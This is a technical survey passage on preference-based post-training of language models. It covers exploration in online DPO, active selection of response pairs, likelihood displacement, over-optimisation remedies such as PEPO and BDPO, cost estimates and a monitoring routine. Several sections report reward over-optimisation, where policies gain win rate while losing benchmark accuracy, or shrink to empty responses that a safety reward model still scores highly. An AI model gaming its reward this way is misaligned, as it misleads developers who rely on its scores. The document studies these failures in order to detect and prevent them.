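Xie and colleagues propose a small change to online DPO to make its exploration deliberate. One response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the reference model. For each response ỹ from the reference model, they add a term α log π_θ(ỹ | x) to the loss, with α positive. Minimising the loss lowers the probability of answers that the reference model gives often, which leaves more probability for unfamiliar ones. In a small preliminary experiment, the method matched other versions of DPO with considerably fewer labels.

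Li, Oh and Li (2025) show in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that bonuses of this kind can fail. They examined two related methods that add a bonus for giving high scores to the responses that the best KL-penalised policy would produce. That policy stays close to the reference model, so the extra reward goes to responses that the reference model already gives. They prove that with the usual KL penalty, the bonus does not change the resulting policies. Their correction makes the bonus depend explicitly on how rare a response is under the reference model.

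Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, found a problem with which responses the methods compare. Suppose response A is the best of three but has never been labelled, so the scores of B and C relative to A are both uncertain. One of the methods then samples B and C more often and compares them with each other, which produces labels that contain no information about A.

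Xie and colleagues always compare a new response with one from the reference model. This has a different weakness, which is that it takes very many labels to learn which of two new responses is better when both almost always beat the reference model's. Suppose the reference model's usual answer scores 0 and two new answers score 7 and 5. The new answers beat the usual one in 99.9% and 99.3% of comparisons, which are hard to tell apart. If they are compared with each other, the first wins 88% of the time, so fewer labels are needed. Li and Yan therefore draw one response from the current policy and one from the previous version. They prove that this avoids exponentially long delays, but only for a short list of possible responses with no prompts, so the proof does not yet apply to language models.

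Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate the bonus from past comparisons instead. Estimates based on the policy's own samples are noisy, and after a few bad labels the policy may stop giving a kind of response that deserved another try. Their method represents each pair by a vector ψ, the difference between the model's internal features for the two responses, and gives it a bonus proportional to

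$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s\psi_s^\top$$

Here the sum runs over all past pairs, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. With λ = 1 and 99 past pairs that differed only in length, by one unit each, another such pair gets a bonus of 0.1, while a pair that differs only in caution, by one unit, gets a bonus of 1. Zhang and colleagues report consistent improvements over other exploration methods, though the guarantee assumes that quality is a linear function of the features.

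### Planning all the comparisons in advance

Exploration requires labels to arrive during training, but annotation companies usually work in large batches. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) presents a method that chooses all the response pairs before buying any labels. The starting policy writes a pool of responses to each prompt, and a formula assigns a share of the labels to each possible pair.

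The formula comes from experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with allocating a limited number of measurements. Han and colleagues show that, after n labels, the DPO-trained policy falls short of the best one by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I(\theta^*)\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\big)$$

The matrix Σ_D describes which differences between responses the labelled pairs cover, and I(θ*) describes how much an error in each direction would change the best policy. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Given the same pairs, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

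In a simple case with two features, accuracy and tone, errors about accuracy do four times as much harm as errors about tone. If each pair tests one feature and a share w of the labels goes to accuracy, the trace is 4/w + 1/(1−w). Its minimum is 9, reached when two-thirds of the labels go to accuracy.

| Share of pairs that test accuracy | Trace | Labels needed, relative to the best design |
|---|---|---|
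| 67% | 9 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 41 | 4.6 |

Random selection reproduces the pool's mixture of pairs. Compared with this, careful design saves only a tenth of the labels if half the pairs in the pool test accuracy, but almost four-fifths if only one in ten does.

The best design depends on the final policy, which is not yet available, so Han and colleagues calculate the design from the starting policy instead. In simulations, this came close to the best design. Choosing the starting policy's most frequent responses did poorly.

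They also tested the method on language models. With GPT-2-large, film reviews and only 175 labels, it gave higher reward than the baseline at a given KL divergence, both when choosing prompts and when choosing one pair from eight responses per prompt. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, the method selected 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 available pairs, and GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting responses more often than the baseline's. The baselines took the first pairs in the pool or chose arbitrarily, so the experiments do not compare the method with ensembles or the other rules above. The HH-RLHF test also used at least half of the pool, so it is not evidence of a tenfold saving.

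### Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, starting from a supervised fine-tuned version. They had 200,000 training prompts on writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, plus 1,000 prompts for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

The labels in the experiment came from a reward model instead of people. The reward model was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, and was trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses in a pair, converted the difference between its scores to a Bradley-Terry probability, and drew the winner at random with that probability. The labels therefore contained random errors, but the underlying preferences were fixed and consistent.

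The study compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Where the labelled responses come from | How training proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Fit the reward model to all labels, then train the policy |
| Periodic | Latest policy, renewed every 25,600 labels | Retrain both models from the start each time |
| Online | Current policy, renewed every 64 labels | Adjust both models a little after each batch |
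| Information-directed | Current policy, renewed every 64 labels | As online, with an ensemble choosing the pairs |

In the online algorithm, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the simulator compares two randomly chosen responses per prompt. The reward model learns from these labels. The policy then trains on the labelled pair and on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. Finally, it trains on a second batch of 64 prompts, which needs no labels, using the two best and two worst of 16 responses to each.

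#### The ensemble of 100 heads

The information-directed algorithm changes how the system picks the two responses. It adds 100 small networks, called heads, to the reward model, and they all take the same internal features as input. Each head is the sum of a trained part and a part with fixed random weights. Training brings the heads' predictions together where there are labels, but the random parts keep them different where there are none, so disagreement between heads is a rough measure of missing data.

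The 16 responses form 120 pairs. For each pair, each of the 100 heads predicts the probability that the first response wins, and the system sends the pair whose predictions have the largest variance for labelling. The heads add well under 5% to the reward model's parameters. The large network beneath them stays fixed while they train, so training them takes little computing.

#### The affirmative nudge

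Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse, or lowering the learning rate to delay it, both gave a worse final policy. Asghari and colleagues avoided the collapse by adding a small positive constant ε to the training signal. For a response y compared with y′, the update is

$$\left(P(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

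minus a KL term that keeps the policy near a moving average of its own recent weights. P is the reward model's estimate of the chance that y wins.

If P is 0.8, the signal without the nudge is +0.3 for the better response and −0.3 for the worse one. With ε = 0.05 (an invented value, since the paper does not give the real one), the signals become +0.35 and −0.25. The system still pushes the responses apart, but on balance it makes the policy's own responses more likely. This plausibly helps because lowering the probability of one response raises that of other text, which may be nonsense. The paper shows that the nudge works but does not test why.

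#### The measured gain and the projected one

The information-directed algorithm used fewer than 20,000 labels to reach the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000, a measured gain of more than ten times in data efficiency. This gain applies to the complete system. Online training with random pairs also did much better than offline training, and the paper doesn't report how many labels the ensemble alone saved.

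The 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate w after n labels with

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

using separate values of a and b for each algorithm. The fitted curves predict that 1 million labels with the new method would match 1 billion with offline training. The offline curve therefore has to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as anyone tested, and the other curve for at least five times as many.

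The prediction is also sensitive to small errors in b. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at 1 million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If the offline value were 10% higher and the gain at 20,000 labels stayed the same, the projected gain at 1 million would be about 460. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate. If either levelled off below that, as policies did in the studies by Hou and colleagues and at ByteDance, the ratio would be meaningless.

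#### How much computing it probably took

The paper doesn't report how much computing each method used, but the number of responses each generated can be estimated from the procedure. The new method samples about 32 responses per label, 16 for the labelled prompt and 16 for the extra one. Offline training samples about four, two for labelling and two for training the policy. To reach the same win rate, the new method probably generated about 640,000 responses for its 20,000 labels, about 20% fewer than the 800,000 that offline training generated for its 200,000 labels.

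Counting the other steps by the earlier rules gives these totals per label, where N is the number of parameters and T is the sequence length.

| Step | Information-directed | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 64NT | 8NT |
| Scoring with the reward model | 96NT | 4NT |
| Reward model update | 12NT | 12NT |
| Moving-average model, for the KL term | 16NT | 4NT |
| Policy update | 48NT | 12NT |
| Total per label | 236NT | 40NT |
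| Total for 20,000 and 200,000 labels | 4.7 million NT | 8.0 million NT |

The new method uses about six times as much computing per label but needs only a tenth of the labels, so total computing falls by about 40%. With 1,000-token sequences, 5% utilisation for generation and 40% for everything else, it would take about 270 A100-hours, compared with 380 for offline training. At $4.10 per GPU-hour, the total cost would be about $11,100 instead of $101,600 with $0.50 labels, and $1,400 instead of $4,600 with $0.015 labels. By the break-even rule, the method would save money at any label price, because it also reduces computing.

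This estimate leaves out the computing used by failed versions of the algorithms, all four of which Asghari and colleagues developed by trial and error. It also leaves out the 100 heads, the evaluation of saved checkpoints and any difference in response length. With human labellers, the largest omission could be waiting time. The 20,000 labels arrive in 313 batches, and each batch depends on the one before. If people took an hour over each batch, the processors would be idle for most of 13 days, while offline labels can all be collected at once.

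#### What the win rate measures

The simulator that supplied the labels also judged the final responses, so a higher win rate shows that the policy learned the simulator's preferences faster, including any bias towards length or style. Human preferences are less consistent, and an ensemble might use up labels on pairs that people disagree about. Asghari and colleagues also report no benchmark results, so a loss of other abilities would not appear in their evaluation. They used internal prompts and did not aim to give enough detail to reproduce the system.

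### Random selection as a strong baseline

A month later, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO and found no consistent benefit. The researchers used LoRA to train four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each. Labels came from GPT-5 models or from three reward models: the weak DeBERTa, the stronger 8-billion-parameter Skywork, and Beaver, which specialises in safety.

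The active rule first chose prompts by entropy, then chose the response pairs with the largest gap between the policy's implied scores. The baseline chose pairs at random from the policy's responses. Both had the same budget for labels and training, and every setting ran with three seeds.

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. The table shows win rates against the model before DPO for some of these combinations.

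| Task and judge | Model | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instructions, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Instructions, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% | 61.5% |

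With GPT-5 labels on general instructions, active selection left the model no better than before DPO. The random runs in the last row varied by 22 points between seeds, so active selection's clear lead there may not be reliable.

Active selection also took 20.2 times as long as random selection. One cycle of choosing pairs, labelling them and updating the policy took 180.93 seconds on an H200, compared with 8.95 seconds for random selection. The extra time adds little to the total cost when people supply the labels. At $4.10 per GPU-hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about $0.20, or 0.3 cents per label if a cycle collects 64 labels. With $0.50 labels, the rule would pay for itself by saving one label in 100. With $0.015 labels, it would have to save about one in six. The rule's failure to save labels consistently is a stronger objection than its computing cost.

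#### Win rates that rise while the model gets worse

Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks before and after training. With DeBERTa labels, some policies had win rates above 90% but had lost more than 10 points of benchmark accuracy. When asked what naphthalene does, one model trained this way replied with a remark about an election.

In another run, with Gemma-2B and the safety reward model, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 updates, 59 after 200 and 4 after 300. After 500 updates, all 16 test responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%, presumably because the reward model scored empty responses as safe.

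Gemma-2B is also the model that active selection seemed to help. On the harmlessness task, random selection lowered its benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with Beaver labels and 12.4 points with DeBERTa labels. With active selection, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4. The random runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 16 points with Beaver labels. Three runs would give this average and standard deviation if one lost about 28 points and the other two barely changed, so a large drop in a single run may explain the difference.

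The results on general instructions support that doubt. With Skywork labels, Gemma-2B lost 9.6 points on average with random selection and 9.4 with active selection. With DeBERTa labels, Llama-3.2-3B gained 1.1 points with random selection but lost 9.4 with active selection. Across all 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded 9 points six times with random selection and three times with active selection. Active selection may make collapses less frequent, but it does not prevent them.

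### How both results can hold

The two studies differ in almost every part of the design:

| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Use of labels | Train a reward model, which trains the policy | Train the policy directly with DPO |
| Selection rule | Disagreement among 100 heads | Entropy, then largest implied gap |
| Baseline for the main claim | Offline training | Online training with random pairs |
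| Policy | 9 billion parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, with LoRA |
| Labels | Up to 200,000 | About 10,000 per run |
| Evaluation | Win rate with the simulator | Win rate and seven benchmarks |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' different baselines. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold gain against offline training, so it includes the benefit of fresh responses. Oh and colleagues gave fresh responses to both of their methods, so their comparison excludes that benefit. The equivalent comparison in Asghari and colleagues' study is between the online and information-directed algorithms. The ensemble improved the result there too, but by less than tenfold.

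The selection rules may explain most of the rest. A large implied gap means the policy already strongly favours one response, so the DPO update is small unless the label is wrong. The rule of choosing the largest gaps also cannot rank the pairs at the start of training, because the policy equals the reference model and every implied gap is zero. *CoAct* attributes the opposite rule, choosing the smallest gaps, to the same 2024 work, so the name "active preference learning" covers methods that would pick different pairs. Oh and colleagues tested only one of these methods and list this as a limitation.

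The reward model also matters, because it generalizes from each label to later responses, including those in unlabelled batches. In DPO, a label affects the policy only through the pair it belongs to. Asghari and colleagues tried online training without a reward model and found that it performed somewhat better than offline training but much worse than their main algorithm.

The number of labels is a weaker explanation, because on the fitted curves the complete Google DeepMind system would still have about a fourfold advantage over offline training at 10,000 labels. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from a well-pretrained model are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to work well. This agrees with the accuracy-and-tone example, where careful design saves little if the pool is balanced. But the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was also well pretrained, so their suggestion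 cannot be the whole explanation.

The studies' results may also be more similar than they appear, because the evaluations differed. Oh and colleagues found large losses of accuracy only because they measured more than the win rate. The responses printed by Asghari and colleagues are coherent, so their policy did not collapse into empty answers, but a smaller loss on benchmarks could have gone unnoticed.

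One experiment could separate the main causes. It would train the same model online in six ways, combining two uses of the labels (a reward model or DPO alone) with three selection rules (random, largest implied gap and ensemble disagreement). In the DPO runs, the ensemble would be used only to choose pairs. Every run would generate 16 responses per prompt and use the same prompts and number of labels. Standard benchmarks and judges that supplied no labels would be used to evaluate the results. If the ensemble helped in both settings, the problem in Oh and colleagues' study was the selection rule. If it helped only with a reward model, the problem was DPO. With 20,000 AI labels per run and five seeds, the 30 runs would cost at most about $42,000 at the prices above. Repeating them with a 2-billion-parameter model would show whether model size matters.

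### Adaptive pairs and the square-root-log law

A tenfold saving in labels is compatible with the law described earlier. Because quality grows only with the square root of log M, going from 20,000 to 200,000 labels gives about a third as much improvement as going from 600 to 300,000.

The law of Aouad and colleagues limits what M labels can achieve when the responses are of ordinary quality. It does not cover adaptive collection, because in an online run earlier labels have already improved the policy that writes later responses.

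Suppose response quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 1,000 responses scores 3.24 on average, and the best of 2,000 scores about 3.4. If training on labels for the first 1,000 raises the policy's average by 2 points without reducing its spread, the best of the next 1,000 scores 5.24 on average. Without this training, finding a response that good would take about 7 million draws.

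The other half of the law still applies, because the limit set by KL divergence does not depend on how developers chose the pairs. A policy that averages 5.24 points above its starting level must have a KL divergence of at least 13.7 from the starting policy. The law also covers the design by Han and colleagues, because it fixes all the pairs before any labels arrive. The design can reduce the number of labels needed for a given quality, but under the law's assumptions further labels would still have the same steeply diminishing returns.

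## Unstable training and the cost of failed runs

The savings calculated so far hold only if every run produces a usable model. Some runs fail, and others work only after a long search for good settings, so the total cost of getting a usable model can be much higher than the cost of one run. Failure is also easy to miss, because the training loss may keep falling while the model gets worse.

### How both responses can become less likely

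Let a be the change in the log-probability of the preferred response since the start of DPO, and b the change for the rejected one. The loss on the pair is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta(a-b)}\right)$$

The loss depends only on the difference a − b. The table shows three outcomes for β = 0.1 that all have the same loss, down from 0.69 at the start.

| Probability of the preferred response | Probability of the rejected response | Loss |
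|---|---|---|
| 10 times higher | 10 times lower | 0.49 |
| Unchanged | 100 times lower | 0.49 |
| 10 times lower | 1,000 times lower | 0.49 |

In the last row, both answers about garlic have become rarer, and the probability they lost has gone to answers that nobody compared. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it.

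This may seem odd, because each DPO update tries to raise the probability of the preferred response. But both responses share the same weights. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of their log-probabilities, a small step of size η changes the two log-probabilities by about

$$\Delta_w = \eta\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right), \qquad \Delta_l = \eta\left(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

The gap grows by η‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, but the preferred response still becomes less likely whenever g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². For example, if ‖g_w‖² = 1, ‖g_l‖² = 4 and g_w · g_l = 1.5, the log-probability of the preferred response changes by −0.5η and that of the rejected response by −2.5η. This requires the gradients to point in similar directions, which is most likely when the responses are similar. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) summarises several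 studies that attribute the drop to pairs with similar responses. These studies also find that DPO tends to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct and lost probability usually goes to wrong ones.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured the effect on a 410-million-parameter model trained on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 11.9 and that of the rejected ones by 26.4. A fall of 11.9 makes a response about 150,000 times less likely, though for a 100-token response this is only about 11% on average per token. The log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.9.

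When training pushes down an unlikely answer, the most likely answer gains probability because of the softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down only the last. One gradient step of size 1 on the network's outputs changes the probabilities to 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The middle answer loses about half its probability, although no label applied to it. Over many updates, this reduces the variety of the model's responses.

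A falling likelihood is not always harmful, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* points out that developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO. If those responses look like samples from the reference model, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] \approx -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

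The right-hand side is zero at the start and negative after any change to the policy, so the average must fall even in a good run. In the study's experiments, win rates first rose as the likelihood fell, and then declined. A developer therefore can't decide when to stop from the log-probability alone.

A short trial can end before the implied score of the preferred response starts to fall. In *ACPO* (2026), which trained models that take both images and text, this score rose at first under DPO and dropped markedly only after step 1,000.

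### Drift, length and sudden collapse

Many training logs contain the log-ratios of the responses in the dataset, but these don't measure the KL divergence that the penalty is meant to limit. To estimate that divergence, developers have to sample new responses from the policy and average log(π_θ/π_ref) over them.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) report an extreme example of drift in *Rethinking DPO*. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, and its KL divergence reached 372, compared with 10 for best-of-60,000 sampling. When asked to solve x² + 3 = 12, the model kept repeating one equation. The learning rate was 50 to 100 times as high as in the study's main experiments, so the result doesn't show how common such drift is.

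Responses often grow longer because labellers and judges tend to prefer long answers. In the *Scaling Laws* study, length explained more of the variation in the implied scores for a 1-billion-parameter model than for larger ones, and more when a strong KL constraint left the policy little room to change. Penalising length did not prevent over-optimisation.

Quality can also collapse suddenly in online training, as it did in the earlier online algorithms that the affirmative nudge was designed to fix. The reward model's score may not show the collapse, since it can stay high for empty responses.

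### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO policies can get worse with more training even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* showed in 2024. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a variant whose loss falls to zero at a fixed margin. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and method, 63 settings in all.

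The policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With weak KL constraints, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best a quarter of the way through the first epoch. The smallest model over-optimised soonest. IPO was the most resistant to over-optimisation and showed little or no decline at the largest model size.

Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied scores predicted the win rate among models of the same size, partly because very different policies can have the same loss.

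Longer training also gives more weight to a small number of pairs. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how strongly each of 1,000 pairs pushed on GPT-2 during training. The top tenth of pairs supplied about 11% of the total push at first and 40% to 44% after 1,000 epochs. These pairs remain the hardest to fit. If many of them have wrong labels, longer training will increasingly fit the model to those errors.

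### PEPO: an ensemble that has to agree

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses several policies to guard against the mistakes of any single one. Its method, PEPO, splits the preference pairs into L equal parts and trains a separate LoRA adapter on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. To generate text, PEPO gives each candidate token the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns to it, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

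Suppose three members give one token probabilities of 60%, 50% and 10%, and another token 30%, 30% and 25%. The first token has the higher average, but PEPO favours the second because its lowest probability is higher (25% compared with 10%). An error that only one member has learned therefore has little effect.

The experiments used UltraFeedback and compared each trained policy with its starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell substantially on every model tested. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off when it used three members for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two for each of two 7-billion-parameter models. Using more members on the smaller models lowered the win rate because each member learned from fewer pairs.

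The table compares PEPO with two other methods designed to limit over-optimisation, each at its best epoch. χ²PO penalises large departures from the reference model more heavily than DPO does.

| Method | Llama, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1% | 87.2% |
| χ²PO | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| DPO with a supervised loss term | 69.7% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points, but they reflect only the choice of questions. All runs used one seed, so random variation in training could account for some of the differences.

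The theory also offers less support than the paper's title suggests. The proof covers only a finite list of prompts and responses, and it requires many more members than the experiments used. For one prompt with 20 possible responses and 95% confidence, the formula requires 32 members, but three members worked best in a simulation of a problem that size.

#### What PEPO costs

An epoch for the 8-billion-parameter model took 3.61 hours with one ensemble member and 0.90 hours with four members training in parallel. Four GPUs running for 0.90 hours use 3.6 GPU-hours, so the ensemble saves waiting time but no GPU-hours. The adapters share one frozen model, and each has about 0.5% to 1.5% as many parameters as that model.

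The extra computing comes later, during generation, because every member has to process every token of every response. With three members, generation takes 6NT FLOPs per response instead of 2NT. For an 8-billion-parameter model, generating about 80,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each uses as many extra FLOPs as the entire DPO run in the earlier example.

Combining the members token by token is already a shortcut. The exact method generates whole responses and rejects those on which the members disagree. On an A100, the AlpacaEval test took about 1.25 hours with the shortcut and about 80 hours with the exact method, which often reached its limit of about 16 attempts per answer. A looser acceptance rule reduced the 80 hours to around 4.

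PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights, so developers could not simply follow it with reinforcement learning, the way Ai2 did after DPO for Olmo 3. It therefore suits the last stage of training.

Barla and colleagues reject early stopping as an alternative because the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss did not have the best win rate. That is a good reason not to use the loss to decide when to stop. They also say that developers cannot monitor the win rate during training, but their own experiments measured it after every epoch. One measurement took about half an hour on a GH200, even with the slower ensemble. Developers can therefore use the win rate instead if they are willing to spend the extra computing time.

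### Limiting the push on rejected responses

Other methods change the loss so that training cannot gain so much by suppressing the rejected response. Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, or BDPO, which replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

With λ = 0.5, the probability the mixture assigns to a response can't fall below half the reference model's, so suppressing the rejected response can add at most log 2, or 0.69, to the gap in log-probabilities. Any further increase has to come from making the preferred response more likely. Once the rejected response is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, the loss pushes on it only 9% as strongly as on the preferred one.

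From then on, BDPO mostly teaches the policy to imitate the preferred responses. This could be a drawback when imitating them makes the policy worse, as it did for Olmo 3.

On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 27.2 with BDPO and 25.3 with DPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 with BDPO and 72.7 with DPO. These gains are uncertain because the researchers ran each setting once and reported the best combination of learning rate and number of epochs. With only 541 prompts in the test, the smaller model's scores also have a standard error of nearly 2 points.

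Three epochs on UltraFeedback with the smaller model took 6 hours 10 minutes on four RTX 3090 cards (24.7 GPU-hours) with either method. Adding a supervised loss term to DPO took two minutes longer. Trying both learning rates in the study takes 49 GPU-hours per method, which adds more computing time than switching methods or adding the loss term.

Mouiche and Bahi instead multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate depends on s, the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. With their default settings, the gate is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.08 at s = 0.05. Training therefore continues to lower the probability of plausible rejected responses but mostly leaves alone those that are already very unlikely.

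The comparison on the 410-million-parameter model measures changes in log-probability. Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the implied scores towards fixed targets, and DPO-Shift reduces the weight of rejected responses by the same amount for every pair.

| Method | Gap | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Extended supervised training, then DPO | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
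| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| DPO with a gate | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

DPO and DPO-Shift have the widest gaps but also suppress unrelated text the most, so a wide gap in the log does not prove that a run went well. The gate needs tuning, though. With an untuned threshold, one variant's gate barely activated on this model, and the preferred responses still lost 5.4.

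### The expected cost of a usable run

Suppose one run costs c and a share p of runs succeeds. If the failures are independent, a developer needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success. With S as the cost of searching for settings, the expected cost is

$$\text{cost per usable run} = \frac{c}{p} + S$$

In this invented example, method A uses a third less compute per run than method B, but it fails more often and has more settings to tune. Each tuning trial uses a quarter of the compute of a full run.

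| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours per run | 100 | 150 |
| Share of runs that succeed | 50% | 90% |
| GPU-hours per success, before the search | 200 | 167 |
| Search | 8 trials, 200 GPU-hours | 4 trials, 150 GPU-hours |
| Total GPU-hours | 400 | 317 |
| Cost at $4.10 per GPU-hour | $1,640 | $1,300 |

Method A would have to succeed in 86% of its runs to match B. If the developers need ten usable runs and search only once, a 62% success rate is enough, because one search serves all ten.

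Detecting failures early also helps A more than B. If developers stop each failed run after a fraction f of its length, c/p becomes

$$c\left(1 + f\,\frac{1-p}{p}\right)$$

With f = 0.2, the totals fall to 320 GPU-hours for A and 303 for B, so most of the difference disappears.

Published papers rarely report p. Barla et al. and Cho et al. ran each setting once, so their results don't include a failure rate. Developers can estimate p from their own past runs, but they should count only failures due to chance. If a setting fails because the learning rate is too high, it will probably fail with another seed too, and the money is better spent on searching for a setting that works.

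The cost of labels belongs in c if a failed run uses them up. An online run does, because people label the current policy's responses and a new attempt will produce different ones. The online, information-directed method in the previous section would cost about $11,100 per attempt with human labels, compared with $101,600 for offline training to the same win rate. If offline training always succeeds and neither method needs a search, the online method stays cheaper as long as at least 11% of its runs succeed. With AI labels, the costs are $1,400 and $4,600, and the threshold rises to 30%.

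### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Extra computing | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | None per step, but the run may need more steps | Training may stop before the policy has learned enough |
| Stronger KL penalty (larger β) | None per step | Smaller possible improvement |
| Early stopping on win rate | About $8 per checkpoint | Noisy measurements |
| Supervised loss term | Under 1% in the BDPO study | The policy may mostly imitate |
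| BDPO or a gate | None measurable for BDPO | Another setting to tune |
| Ensemble | L times the FLOPs for generation | Each member learns from fewer labels |

The simplest remedy is a lower learning rate. When runs by Deng and colleagues produced chaotic text, reducing the rate by 40% fixed the problem.

A larger β reduces drift but doesn't set a firm limit, because the DPO loss keeps falling however wide the gap a − b becomes. IPO's squared loss instead has a target, which in one common form is β(a − b) = 1. With β = 0.1, the target gap is 10, and the loss rises if the gap exceeds that.

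The estimate for early stopping assumes 500 test prompts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge at $0.015 per comparison, and an 8-billion-parameter policy. Developers should use different prompts for the final test, because choosing the checkpoint and testing it on the same prompts will inflate the result.

A supervised term with weight α adds the loss −α log π_θ(y_w | x). The gradient that raises the log-probability of the preferred response then has weight βσ(−β(a − b)) + α. With the common values β = 0.1 and α = 1, DPO contributes 0.05 at the start and less as the gap widens, so the supervised term is at least 20 times as strong. In the 100-epoch experiment, this combination kept the preferred responses likely, but the model still drifted to a KL divergence of 347. In Cho and colleagues' plots, the loss with α = 0.01 or 0.1 has the same weakness as plain DPO. Finding the best α therefore requires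 a search, which takes far more compute than the term itself.

### A monitoring routine

Before the run, developers can set aside 200 prompts and choose a judge that supplies no training labels. At each check, the policy generates four responses per prompt, and the judge compares one of them with the starting model's response. The developers save the checkpoint and record the win rate, the KL divergence on the new responses, the average length, the share of empty or repetitive responses, and how much the four responses differ. They also separately log the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses, and run a small benchmark to detect lost abilities.

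For the 8-billion-parameter model, ten checks cost about $39, mostly for the judge. This adds 3% to 7% to the cost of the earlier GRPO run. The offline DPO run costs only $23, so three or four checks are more sensible for it.

A win rate measured on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so developers should act on a decline only if it appears in two consecutive checks or exceeds about 10 points.

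| Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| Preferred responses become less likely, but the win rate still rises | Continue, and keep saving checkpoints |
| Preferred responses become less likely and the win rate falls | Stop and keep the best checkpoint; next time, try a lower learning rate, then BDPO or a supervised term |
| KL divergence rises, but the win rate doesn't | Stop; raise β or lower the learning rate |
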